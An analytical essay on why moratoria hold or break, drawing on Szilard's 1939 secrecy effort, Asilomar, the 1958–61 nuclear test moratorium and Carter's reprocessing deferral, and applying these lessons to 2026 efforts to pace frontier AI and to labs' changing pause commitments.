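Suppose twenty research groups could do a dangerous experiment, all of them promise not to, and each has a 5% chance of breaking the promise over the next year. The chance that all twenty keep it is 0.95^20, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that at least one breaks it. To get that below 10%, each group would have to be about 99.5% reliable. Smaller agreements are much easier to maintain. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 had three members, and at 5% each the chance of a break would have been 14%.

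The calculation assumes that the groups decide independently. Groups that read the same evidence and talk to each other tend to keep or break the moratorium together. This dependence makes a first break less likely than 64%, but it makes a second more likely once the first has happened, because the remaining groups are then giving up results without protecting anyone.

How much one defector matters depends on the kind of harm the moratorium is meant to prevent. One group can reveal a secret to the whole world, while a factory that keeps using a banned solvent does only its own share of the damage.

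### The unilateralist's curse

It would be natural to blame a break on greed or ambition, but Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that it can happen when everybody means well. In their model, each of N agents wants to act only if the act does more good than harm. Nobody knows the act's true value, so each agent sees that value plus a random error. If p is the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful act for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does is

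1 − (1 − p)^N

If an act's true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single agent has about a 16% chance of going ahead with it. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty. Even if the group's average opinion is sensible, the most optimistic member decides whether the act happens. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse.

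Recruiting decent people isn't enough to protect a moratorium, because the group that breaks it will tend to be the one that most underestimates the hazard, and that group will believe it is doing good.

The unilateralist's curse also applies when an agreement needs everybody's consent, because the member who thinks worst of it can block it, as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a resolution. A lone intervener should worry for the same reason. Someone who shuts down something that twenty colleagues would have left running may be the only one who saw the danger, or may have made the biggest mistake.

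Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The agents can pool their evidence to make fewer separate mistakes. They can defer to a vote or an existing institution. Or each agent can require a higher estimated value before acting, which works even if they never communicate. In one version of the model, an agent with three peers should act only if it estimates the action's value to be at least one standard deviation above zero.

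They also discuss the objection that many people who acted alone are now seen as having been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. A blog post titled *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the objection further. Another post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, disputes that the curse affects all agents regardless of how they reason. The original paper agrees that sufficiently rational agents can correct for it. Explaining the curse to the members of a moratorium is therefore an easy precaution, although it won't restrain anyone whose main aim is to be first.

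### Szilard's request for silence in 1939

In January 1939, physicists in New York learned that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split other nuclei in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee with no job or home, had been worrying about chain reactions for more than five years. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct what Szilard did next.

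Szilard first asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was also working on fission. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered saying that he felt nobody should publish if the neutrons were detected. The letter, preserved in the Joliot-Szilard correspondence, is much more tentative. Szilard called it "merely a precaution" to explain a cable he might send some weeks later, and he admitted that his colleagues had reached no definite conclusions. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, describing his own fission experiments without mentioning secrecy.

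No cable came. The French assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they published the news that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia group had found the same thing and sent its papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and his friend Edward Teller argued for holding them back. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to respect the majority, and asked the journal to wait. When the French article arrived, Fermi thought there was no secret left. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going.

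On 31 March another of Szilard's friends, Victor Weisskopf, cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that the date established who came first, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Within about a week, the organisers had the support of two prominent British physicists, a rival group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but agreed to go along. The organisers still needed the French to agree.

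Joliot's team replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already told the press about the Washington group's results. That was a misunderstanding, since those results concerned a harmless kind of delayed neutron. Szilard explained this by cable, and Joliot answered that his opinion was "to publish now". On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. After reading it, physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries soon began officially supported research.

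Joliot's reasons are easy to sympathise with. He believed in open science, expected industrial power long before any bomb, and needed published discoveries to raise money. He also doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual pact. Later that month he wrote to Szilard that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question.

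Szilard could have avoided some of these problems. As far as the French knew, two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics community were behind the scheme. As Weart suggests, a letter from Fermi or Bohr would have carried much more weight. Eight weeks also passed between Szilard's first vague letter and the first real proposal, and the French published during that time.

The attempt failed, but it didn't backfire. Szilard had almost no leverage to lose, and the French would have published anyway.

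### What had changed by 1940

A year later, American physicists agreed to keep results secret, an idea Fermi had called absurd. Szilard started by withholding his own paper on how to build a reactor. He then asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the group's senior administrator, eventually asked him to keep the measurement secret. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

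In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, became chairman of a small uranium committee at the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee released the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a few researchers. Breit told authors that he expected to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within weeks the system covered all American fission research, and the government had no part in it.

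The war explains much of the difference. German troops were chasing the remains of the French army, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure. But Breit's design was also better. He had the National Academy's backing, and he needed cooperation from only one country because scientists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing when the war began. Most importantly, he went to the editors. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through the *Physical Review*, so a physicist who wanted to publish anyway would have needed an editor's help.

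The system came slightly too late to stop the *Physical Review* from publishing the discovery of neptunium on 15 June. The two Berkeley physicists who made the discovery hadn't realised that it was the first step towards plutonium, and so towards a bomb that was easier to build. Protests from as far away as Britain helped Breit win the argument.

Breit's success is a poor precedent for stopping research, because his system kept results from Germany while the work continued, and many of the same physicists then built the bomb.

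### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. After another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object, Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment. When the National Academy of Sciences later chose Berg to lead a committee on such work, he had already given up an experiment of his own.

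By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a practical way to splice DNA from different sources and grow it in bacteria. Alarmed colleagues at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. Eleven scientists signed the resulting letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg et al., 1974): Paul Berg, Boyer, Cohen, David Baltimore, Ronald Davis, David Hogness, Daniel Nathans, Richard Roblin, James Watson, Sherman Weissman and Norton Zinder.

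People often describe the letter as a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but the signers asked for less than that.

| Kind of experiment | What the signers asked for |
|---|---|
| Giving bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance, or resistance or toxin genes they lack | Defer it |
| Joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself | Defer it |
| Joining other animal DNA to DNA from bacteria or their viruses | Weigh it carefully |
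| Other recombinant DNA work | Nothing |

The signers also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. A biologist who disagreed with the letter was therefore being asked only to put off two kinds of experiment for some months. In terms of the twenty groups, this small request kept each group's temptation low.

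Boyer and Cohen's signatures mattered because the two men were giving up part of their own lead. Some Europeans were suspicious even so. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes a Swiss biologist who had heard a colleague accuse the Americans of running a "closed shop", exploring their first results while persuading everyone else to stop.

Berg's group did much to address this. Nathans and Baltimore presented the proposals at meetings in Belgium and New York before the letter came out. Berg then invited European scientists to help organise the conference, telling them that non-Americans had to help write the recommendations. Sydney Brenner of Cambridge accepted and became one of its most influential figures. European governments paid some of the travel costs through the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading biologists. Berg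 gave the Europeans a part in making the plan, whereas Szilard had asked the French to join one that others had already made.

#### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 people, roughly 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes three days of technical argument and some bad temper. A British specialist in gut infections asked which members of one expert panel had ever handled germs that cause epidemics, and the panel sheepishly admitted it had too little experience. Watson, who had signed the letter seven months earlier, called for an end to the moratorium. On the third evening, lawyers explained to the scientists how an injured laboratory worker might sue them.

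The organisers spent that night writing a statement that would let most work resume with precautions matched to its risk, while the most dangerous experiments would wait. Only four or five people voted against it the next day, but they included two of the eleven original signers, Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he hadn't seen the final wording. If the vote had needed to be unanimous, either of them could have blocked the statement.

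The NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules. Full guidelines followed in the summer of 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers on leaving. There were also three levels of biological containment, which required bacteria that were progressively less able to survive outside the laboratory. At the second level, no more than about one in 100 million was supposed to survive there.

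Congress never passed a law on the subject. But the NIH funded the vast majority of American projects and could withhold its money, so the coalition no longer depended on goodwill. The promise among colleagues had held for seven months, and the NIH took over before anyone had much time to tire of it.

The rules loosened substantially at the end of 1978, partly because of evidence. Biologists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous, and virologists who met in England judged that cloning a virus's DNA was no riskier than handling the virus. Competition from Europe also mattered. Cassata and de Chadarevian describe a French commission that approved an experiment under moderate containment, for which American rules required the highest level. In December 1977, EMBO's representative told an NIH hearing what Europeans thought of the strict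 American rules, and the *New York Times* reported that Europe was already doing studies that the United States still barred. As far as anyone can tell, the science did justify looser rules, but the competitive pressure to loosen them would have existed even if it hadn't.

#### Who was missing

The organisers limited public involvement. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, sent the conference an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate themselves wisely and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. Brenner remarked that most participants read the letter and threw it away (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*). Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file nothing until the conference ended.

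Leaving people out probably made agreement easier in 1975, but it created trouble afterwards. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered its own rules for the laboratories at Harvard and MIT. *Asilomar Goes Underground* argues that this turned a question of national research policy into one of urban public health. The National Library of Medicine credits the scientists with calming public fears, but Fredrickson, who ran the NIH when it issued the guidelines, remembers half a decade of "recriminations and anxiety" after the conference.

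Other critics thought the exercise exaggerated the hazard. None of the feared epidemics happened, and EMBO's laboratory in Heidelberg built a high-security facility that soon became obsolete. Fredrickson does not hold the absence of epidemics against the organisers, because nobody could have known about it in 1975, and that seems fair. A stronger criticism is that the organisers gave participants too little time to consider evidence, available at the conference, that the laboratory strain was fairly harmless.

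The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. Baltimore told the conference that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but that the meeting was not designed to address this. According to Cobb, the Soviet Union had already started a secret weapons programme using the technique. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and one gave a short speech about an undivided scientific community. The National Library of Medicine writes that the moratorium was "universally observed". That may be true of open science, but it is hard to believe of military laboratories.

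Despite that large exception, this is a good example of a durable intervention. The motive was safety, the cautious people stayed in charge, and the rules outlasted the emergency. Berg kept his standing and won a Nobel Prize in 1980.

### Carter and nuclear reprocessing

President Jimmy Carter tried leading by example on reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. The plutonium can fuel another reactor, but it can also be used to make a bomb. India demonstrated this in 1974 by exploding a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied.

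On 7 April 1977, Carter announced that the United States would defer commercial reprocessing indefinitely. His predecessor, Gerald Ford, had moved in the same direction six months earlier. Carter hoped other countries would reconsider, but he hadn't secured their agreement, and he said publicly that he wasn't trying to impose his will on allies that already had plants. France then expanded its plant at La Hague, largely with money from foreign customers. Britain approved a large new plant in 1978. Japan opened one in 1977 after negotiating with the United States, whose consent it needed because the fuel was American.

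Critics of the decision argue that the United States gave up its influence over the fuel cycle, the chain of steps from mining uranium to disposing of waste. Countries that wanted reprocessing went to the French and British, who then had more say over where the plutonium ended up. The critics are partly right, but American influence was already shrinking. The United States had stopped taking new orders for enriched uranium in 1974, and European governments were building their own enrichment plants.

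It is hard to give Carter's deferral much of the credit its supporters claim for restraining other countries, because some of that restraint came before he took office. South Korea cancelled its purchase of a reprocessing plant from France in early 1976, and France announced that December that it would stop offering such plants for export. Supporters also point out that West Germany stopped offering them, Taiwan gave up its plans, and France pulled out of a contract in 1978 to build a plant in Pakistan. Another reason for doubt is that American pressure worked best on governments that relied on the United States for military protection. Still, the deferral may have made that pressure easier to apply, since it is awkward to tell another country that it doesn't need a technology you are building yourself.

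Economics weakens both arguments. President Reagan lifted the deferral in 1981, but no American company opened a commercial plant, because reprocessing cost more than buying fresh uranium. Britain accumulated about 140 tonnes of separated plutonium, and in 2025 its government decided to dispose of it. So Carter gave up an industry that would probably have lost money, and some countries that later dropped reprocessing would have done so anyway.

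The deferral slightly reduced American influence and had a modest effect on other countries. It doesn't meet the definition of backfire, because American reprocessing would have added to the world's plutonium, and there is little sign that the French and British were less careful with their plutonium. But it did little to restrain the three countries that mattered most. Carter looked for partners only after announcing his decision, when those countries had already spent money on their plants.

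### The campaign to pace AI in 2026

The campaign to slow AI development grew quickly in the second half of 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow automated AI research. In mid-September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in an essay. Martin reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours.

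Szilard never had support like this. Like Boyer and Cohen in 1974, the leading companies were asking for restraint, and they did so within a day of each other. But the eleven biologists announced that they were deferring experiments, while the chief executives mostly said they would like everyone to slow down. Martin, a former Treasury official, describes their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Joliot held much the same view in April 1939.

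On 29 September the companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. Auditors would be useful in a slowdown, because rivals need someone to confirm whether a lab has stopped. But none of these deadlines requires a company to delay training its next model.

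In November, Amodei proposed something stronger in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. Labs would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Like the Berg letter's proposal, the waiting period would delay one dangerous step and let most other work continue, so each lab would give up relatively little.

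| Group | What it supports or has accepted | What holds it to that |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who signed in July | An international effort to pace AI | Their own convictions |
| Chief executives who spoke in September | A slowdown, preferably by everyone | Their public statements |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Safety teams and outside auditors | A voluntary accord, and the risk of annoying the White House |
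| Chinese developers | None of the above | Nothing |

Investors are also missing from the coalition, and they may be the hardest group for a chief executive to ignore. Martin notes that AI shares fell after the September call, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing, which is at least a real cost. An executive who backs a slowdown in September may find it harder to defend one to new shareholders the following year.

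#### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported, meaning that an industry leader was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable. Large companies can afford assessments and auditors more easily than small ones, and a company near the front might like a rule that preserves the current ranking. Europeans had the same worry about the Americans in 1974.

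The biologists' example suggests two ways to test the charge. One is to look at whom the rules burden most. A 60-to-90-day wait before using a much stronger model mainly affects companies that have such a model, so it would burden Anthropic and its closest rivals far more than a start-up. Licences and fixed compliance costs would burden start-ups more, so critics should look hardest at those. The other test is who writes the rules. Berg let his rivals help draft them, and a public funder took over enforcement. Amodei would be easier to believe if competitors and open-model developers wrote the thresholds with him, and if Anthropic observed the waiting period before the law required it.

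#### What could bind the labs

Martin's account involves four companies rather than twenty groups, but each is much more tempted to break a slowdown. The chance of at least one company breaking it would be 19% if each had a 5% chance of doing so, and 76% if each had a 30% chance, which seems more realistic with a trillion-dollar valuation at stake.

The unilateralist's curse adds to the problem, because the lab that restarts first may honestly believe that its new model is safe. Outside evaluators could help with honest mistakes as well as with cheating. If the same evaluators tested every lab's models and shared what they found, the labs would be less likely to make separate mistakes, and an optimistic lab would have to explain why it disagreed with everyone else.

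No single body can do for AI what the NIH did for recombinant DNA, since private investors pay for most frontier development. The nearest equivalent is probably control over computing power. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, is already one of the six companies in the accord. A government could require anyone buying large numbers of chips to accept audits, including labs that never signed the accord. But this rule would work less well on countries that can make or smuggle chips, and Nvidia would lose sales.

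#### China

The clearest Chinese response to American complaints in 2026 came in a separate dispute over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. In September, American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. The dispute is a bad starting point for negotiating a joint slowdown, but it is weak evidence of whether Beijing would refuse one.

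How much China's absence matters depends partly on how much of Chinese labs' progress comes from distillation, which is disputed. One American official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. If so, a slowdown by the American labs would also slow their Chinese followers, who would have fewer new models to copy. The coalition could then work for a while with only the leaders in it. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation is one factor among several. If they are right, Chinese labs would keep gaining during an American slowdown, though perhaps not as fast as before.

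American negotiators could learn from Berg's decision to invite the Europeans before the rules existed. China is much more likely to accept a waiting period that its own scientists helped define than one written entirely in Washington. The first request should be small, such as agreeing on what counts as a much stronger model and letting outside evaluators test whether a model qualifies. It should also come early. By the time Szilard's group sent the French a definite plan in 1939, the French had already started publishing.

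## Committing in advance to when a halt starts and ends

In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies wanted some assurance that rivals wouldn't take advantage of a slowdown. A company can't provide that assurance just by saying "trust us", because one that planned to cheat would say the same. A prior commitment is a promise or rule, made in advance, about when to stop and when to start again. It might provide the assurance, but only if others expect the company to keep it.

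### Why it can pay to give up an option

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In one of his examples, a buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Telling the seller that $16,000 is his limit achieves little, since buyers always say such things. So he makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

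Two labs that would both like to pause can use the same method. In this table of invented payoffs, the first number in each pair is lab A's and the second is lab B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | −5, 4 |
| A races | 4, −5 | 1, 1 |

Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1. If A promises to pause once B has paused, B has no reason to believe it, because A would then get 4 by racing and only 3 by pausing. But if A leaves a bond worth 2 with an auditor and would forfeit it by breaking the promise, racing after B pauses would bring A only 2. B can now expect A to keep its promise, so B pauses first and A follows. By making one of its own options worse, A has raised both labs' payoffs from 1 to 3, and it never forfeits the bond.

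A promise to pause whatever B does would be much less effective. If B believed it, B would race, because with A paused, B gets 4 points from racing and 3 from pausing. B probably wouldn't believe it, since staying paused while B raced would leave A 6 points worse off than racing too, and A's investors would presumably end the pause before the company collapsed. Schelling pointed out that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. People believe a threat of self-ruin only from someone who looks irrational enough to carry it out, and companies rarely look that way.

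Schelling proposed dividing a promise that is too big to believe into smaller ones. Neither side then risks much at any step, and a side that cheats loses the benefits of all the later steps. A lab that pauses for six weeks and then decides about the next six is much easier to believe than one that promises to stop for five years.

### What the promise has to contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists several things that AI companies' policies share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests and some form of oversight. A commitment that other people can rely on needs six parts:

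- **A trigger.** This should be something people can recognise when it happens, such as a model passing a named test. "When it becomes too dangerous" only postpones the argument.
- **A judge.** Somebody has to decide whether the trigger has occurred, and it shouldn't be only the people who would lose most by stopping.
- **A scope.** Stopping training, stopping release and stopping internal use are very different sacrifices.
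- **An end.** The halt might end on a date, when a safeguard works, or when a named body gives permission.
- **A check.** Rivals need some way of seeing that the halt is real.
- **An answer to rivals who carry on.** Irving's conditional pause, for example, ends if nobody follows.

The payoff table shows roughly how much monitoring matters. Suppose both labs pause, B secretly restarts, and A notices after a fraction f of the period and restarts too. B gets 4f + (1 − f). If A notices within the first two-thirds of the period, this is less than the 3 B would get by honoring the pause. A gets −5f + (1 − f), so agreeing to pause is worthwhile for A if the chance that B cheats is below 1/(1 + 3f). That limit is 67% if A would notice cheating a sixth of the way through the period, but only 25% if A would never notice. Good monitoring therefore lets a lab make agreements with rivals it doesn't trust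 very much.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

By 1958, fallout from nuclear tests worried people worldwide. That summer, Eastern and Western experts meeting in Geneva concluded that about 170 control posts on land and some ships could detect most tests. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for one year from the start of treaty negotiations on 31 October, and to extend the suspension a year at a time if the two sides set up inspections and made progress on disarmament. Britain made a similar offer.

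The Soviet Union tested twice in the first days of November. Eisenhower declared that this released the United States from its promise, but he continued the suspension. After that, none of the three countries tested for almost 34 months.

Each government had announced its own terms, and none had signed an agreement. The inspections never started, because the Soviets regarded them as a cover for spying and new American data suggested that small underground tests were harder to detect than the experts had thought. Other countries could detect most atmospheric explosions from outside, so the lack of inspectors mattered mainly for underground tests. It was also unclear which experiments the halt covered. Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, quietly ran dozens that each released less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT, and American officials decided that these were not weapons tests.

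On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower announced that the United States would consider itself free to resume nuclear testing from the new year, but would give notice first. Nikita Khrushchev had already promised that the Soviet Union wouldn't test unless the Western powers did. He didn't say whether the Western powers included France, which had never joined the moratorium. France exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. The Soviets could therefore claim, whenever it suited them, that the West had broken the terms.

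The Soviet government waited until the Berlin crisis to resume nuclear testing. It announced the decision on 30 August 1961, citing the French tests among its reasons, and set off the first explosion two days later. More than fifty followed that autumn, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests in mid-September and atmospheric tests the next April.

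A series that size takes months to prepare, so the Soviets must have been getting ready while they negotiated. The Americans had been much less ready. In March 1962, President Kennedy said that a free society can't keep its best scientists waiting for an experiment that may never happen, and he ruled out another moratorium without inspections. An honest participant therefore loses readiness as well as time, and the payoff table leaves out the lost readiness.

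#### Whether it backfired

The moratorium ended in the heaviest testing ever. The three countries set off 55 explosions in 1957 and 116 in 1958, when they were hurrying to finish before the suspension. From 1959 to 1962, they and France set off about 250. Four years at the 1957 rate would have meant 220 tests, and four at the 1958 rate would have meant 464, so the moratorium may have prevented many tests or none. It looks worse when judged by fallout, because many of the tests in 1961 and 1962 were enormous.

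Even so, this wasn't a full backfire, because the United States kept its weapons, laboratories and ability to test, and resumed testing within about two weeks. The Soviets may have gained some months in developing very large warheads, but they had military reasons to test those anyway.

The moratorium also gave negotiators time to learn which tests they could detect without inspectors. In April 1959 Eisenhower suggested banning only atmospheric tests, but Khrushchev turned him down. In June 1963 Kennedy promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't. His promise was much closer to A's conditional promise in the table, and each side could check it with its own instruments. Eight weeks later the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. A member can withdraw on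 three months' notice. France and China refused to sign.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 probably did more than the moratorium to make both leaders want a treaty. But one reason they reached one quickly was that their diplomats had already spent years on the technical arguments, so the moratorium also helped.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in AI. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the company's original policy of September 2023 as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original explanation that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety procedures fell behind.

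The promise always had an exception for rivals, and the exception grew.

| Version | Promise about stopping | If rivals carry on |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Stop if safeguards fall behind | Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The same | May lower the safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones, but must admit the risk and press the American government to act |
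| 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 | The same | No change |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay only in particular situations | No promise to pause alone |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, and free to pause at other times | The same |

In March 2025, Anthropic added new danger thresholds to its safety policy but dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, it decided that its third-level security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under that standard.

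Anthropic (2026) announced the rewritten policy on 24 February, the day Hegseth met Amodei about the military's terms, but the reasons it gave did not involve the Pentagon. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still current in early December, the company argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

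The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy already let the company lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without adequate ones, so Anthropic isn't quite right to say that its old policy required adequate safeguards regardless of what other developers did.

#### When Anthropic will still delay

The current policy contains two promises to delay, and both apply only to "highly capable" models. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if it has helped double the overall rate of AI progress.

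If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

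Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the case that worries people most. One careless or merely secretive lab cancels the promise about careful competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The trigger has also been hard to define. The company clarified it in April 2026 and revised it in July. Under the revision, AI tools can greatly speed up research without crossing the threshold, as long as overall progress is not accelerating.

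The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether the risks are acceptable. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals are creating anyway, the board must also approve it, and so must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. This rule is sensible because "someone else will do it" is the excuse a company is most likely to abuse. But the board can change the whole policy after consulting the trust, and the company need not publish the change until the day it takes effect. This weakens the commitment, just as the bet in Schelling's example would have given the buyer little leverage if he could have cancelled it that morning.

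#### How people reacted

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that safety promises from any AI lab were worthless. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a "rather negative" first reaction but notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place. The new policy also added regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

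Schelling's argument supports part of Anthropic's case. Few people would have believed that a company with billions of dollars from investors would stay stopped while everyone else went ahead, and if rivals had believed the promise, it might have encouraged them to race. A promise that depends on what rivals do makes more sense. But Anthropic chose conditions that will rarely hold, and it gave up the old promise before anything had tested it, so its rivals will probably discount the next one.

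An Anthropic board member wrote that the company wanted to avoid "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens once he hears them. If Anthropic expects competition to distort its judgement later, that is a reason to make binding commitments now.

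#### A pause without a promise

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. It paused on 30 November, eleven days after Amodei appeared at the Nasdaq for the company's stock market debut. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reported that Amodei had pushed back training of the next model by at least six weeks and might extend the delay in January if safety and security had not improved enough. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) instead described a six-week delay to the model's public release, with limits on its use by staff. A rival will have trouble matching a pause when two reporters who read the same announcement disagree about what has stopped.

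The delay has an end date and requires Anthropic to give something up, but nobody outside the company decides whether it has made enough progress. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't panic about a six-week delay.

Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next, far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. The gap gives some idea of how much longer the company would wait if its rivals had to wait too. In his November essay on that law, Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The promise is unconditional, but only Anthropic can tell when it has been triggered.

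### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has two main triggers. OpenAI will not release a model with a "High" level of some dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A "Critical" level requires safeguards during development as well. A group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends what to do, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

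OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, then announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. This is more demanding than Anthropic's old exception because it sets a minimum. But that minimum depends on the rival's safeguards, so if every lab promised only to stay slightly above the least careful one, a single reckless company could lower the standard for all of them.

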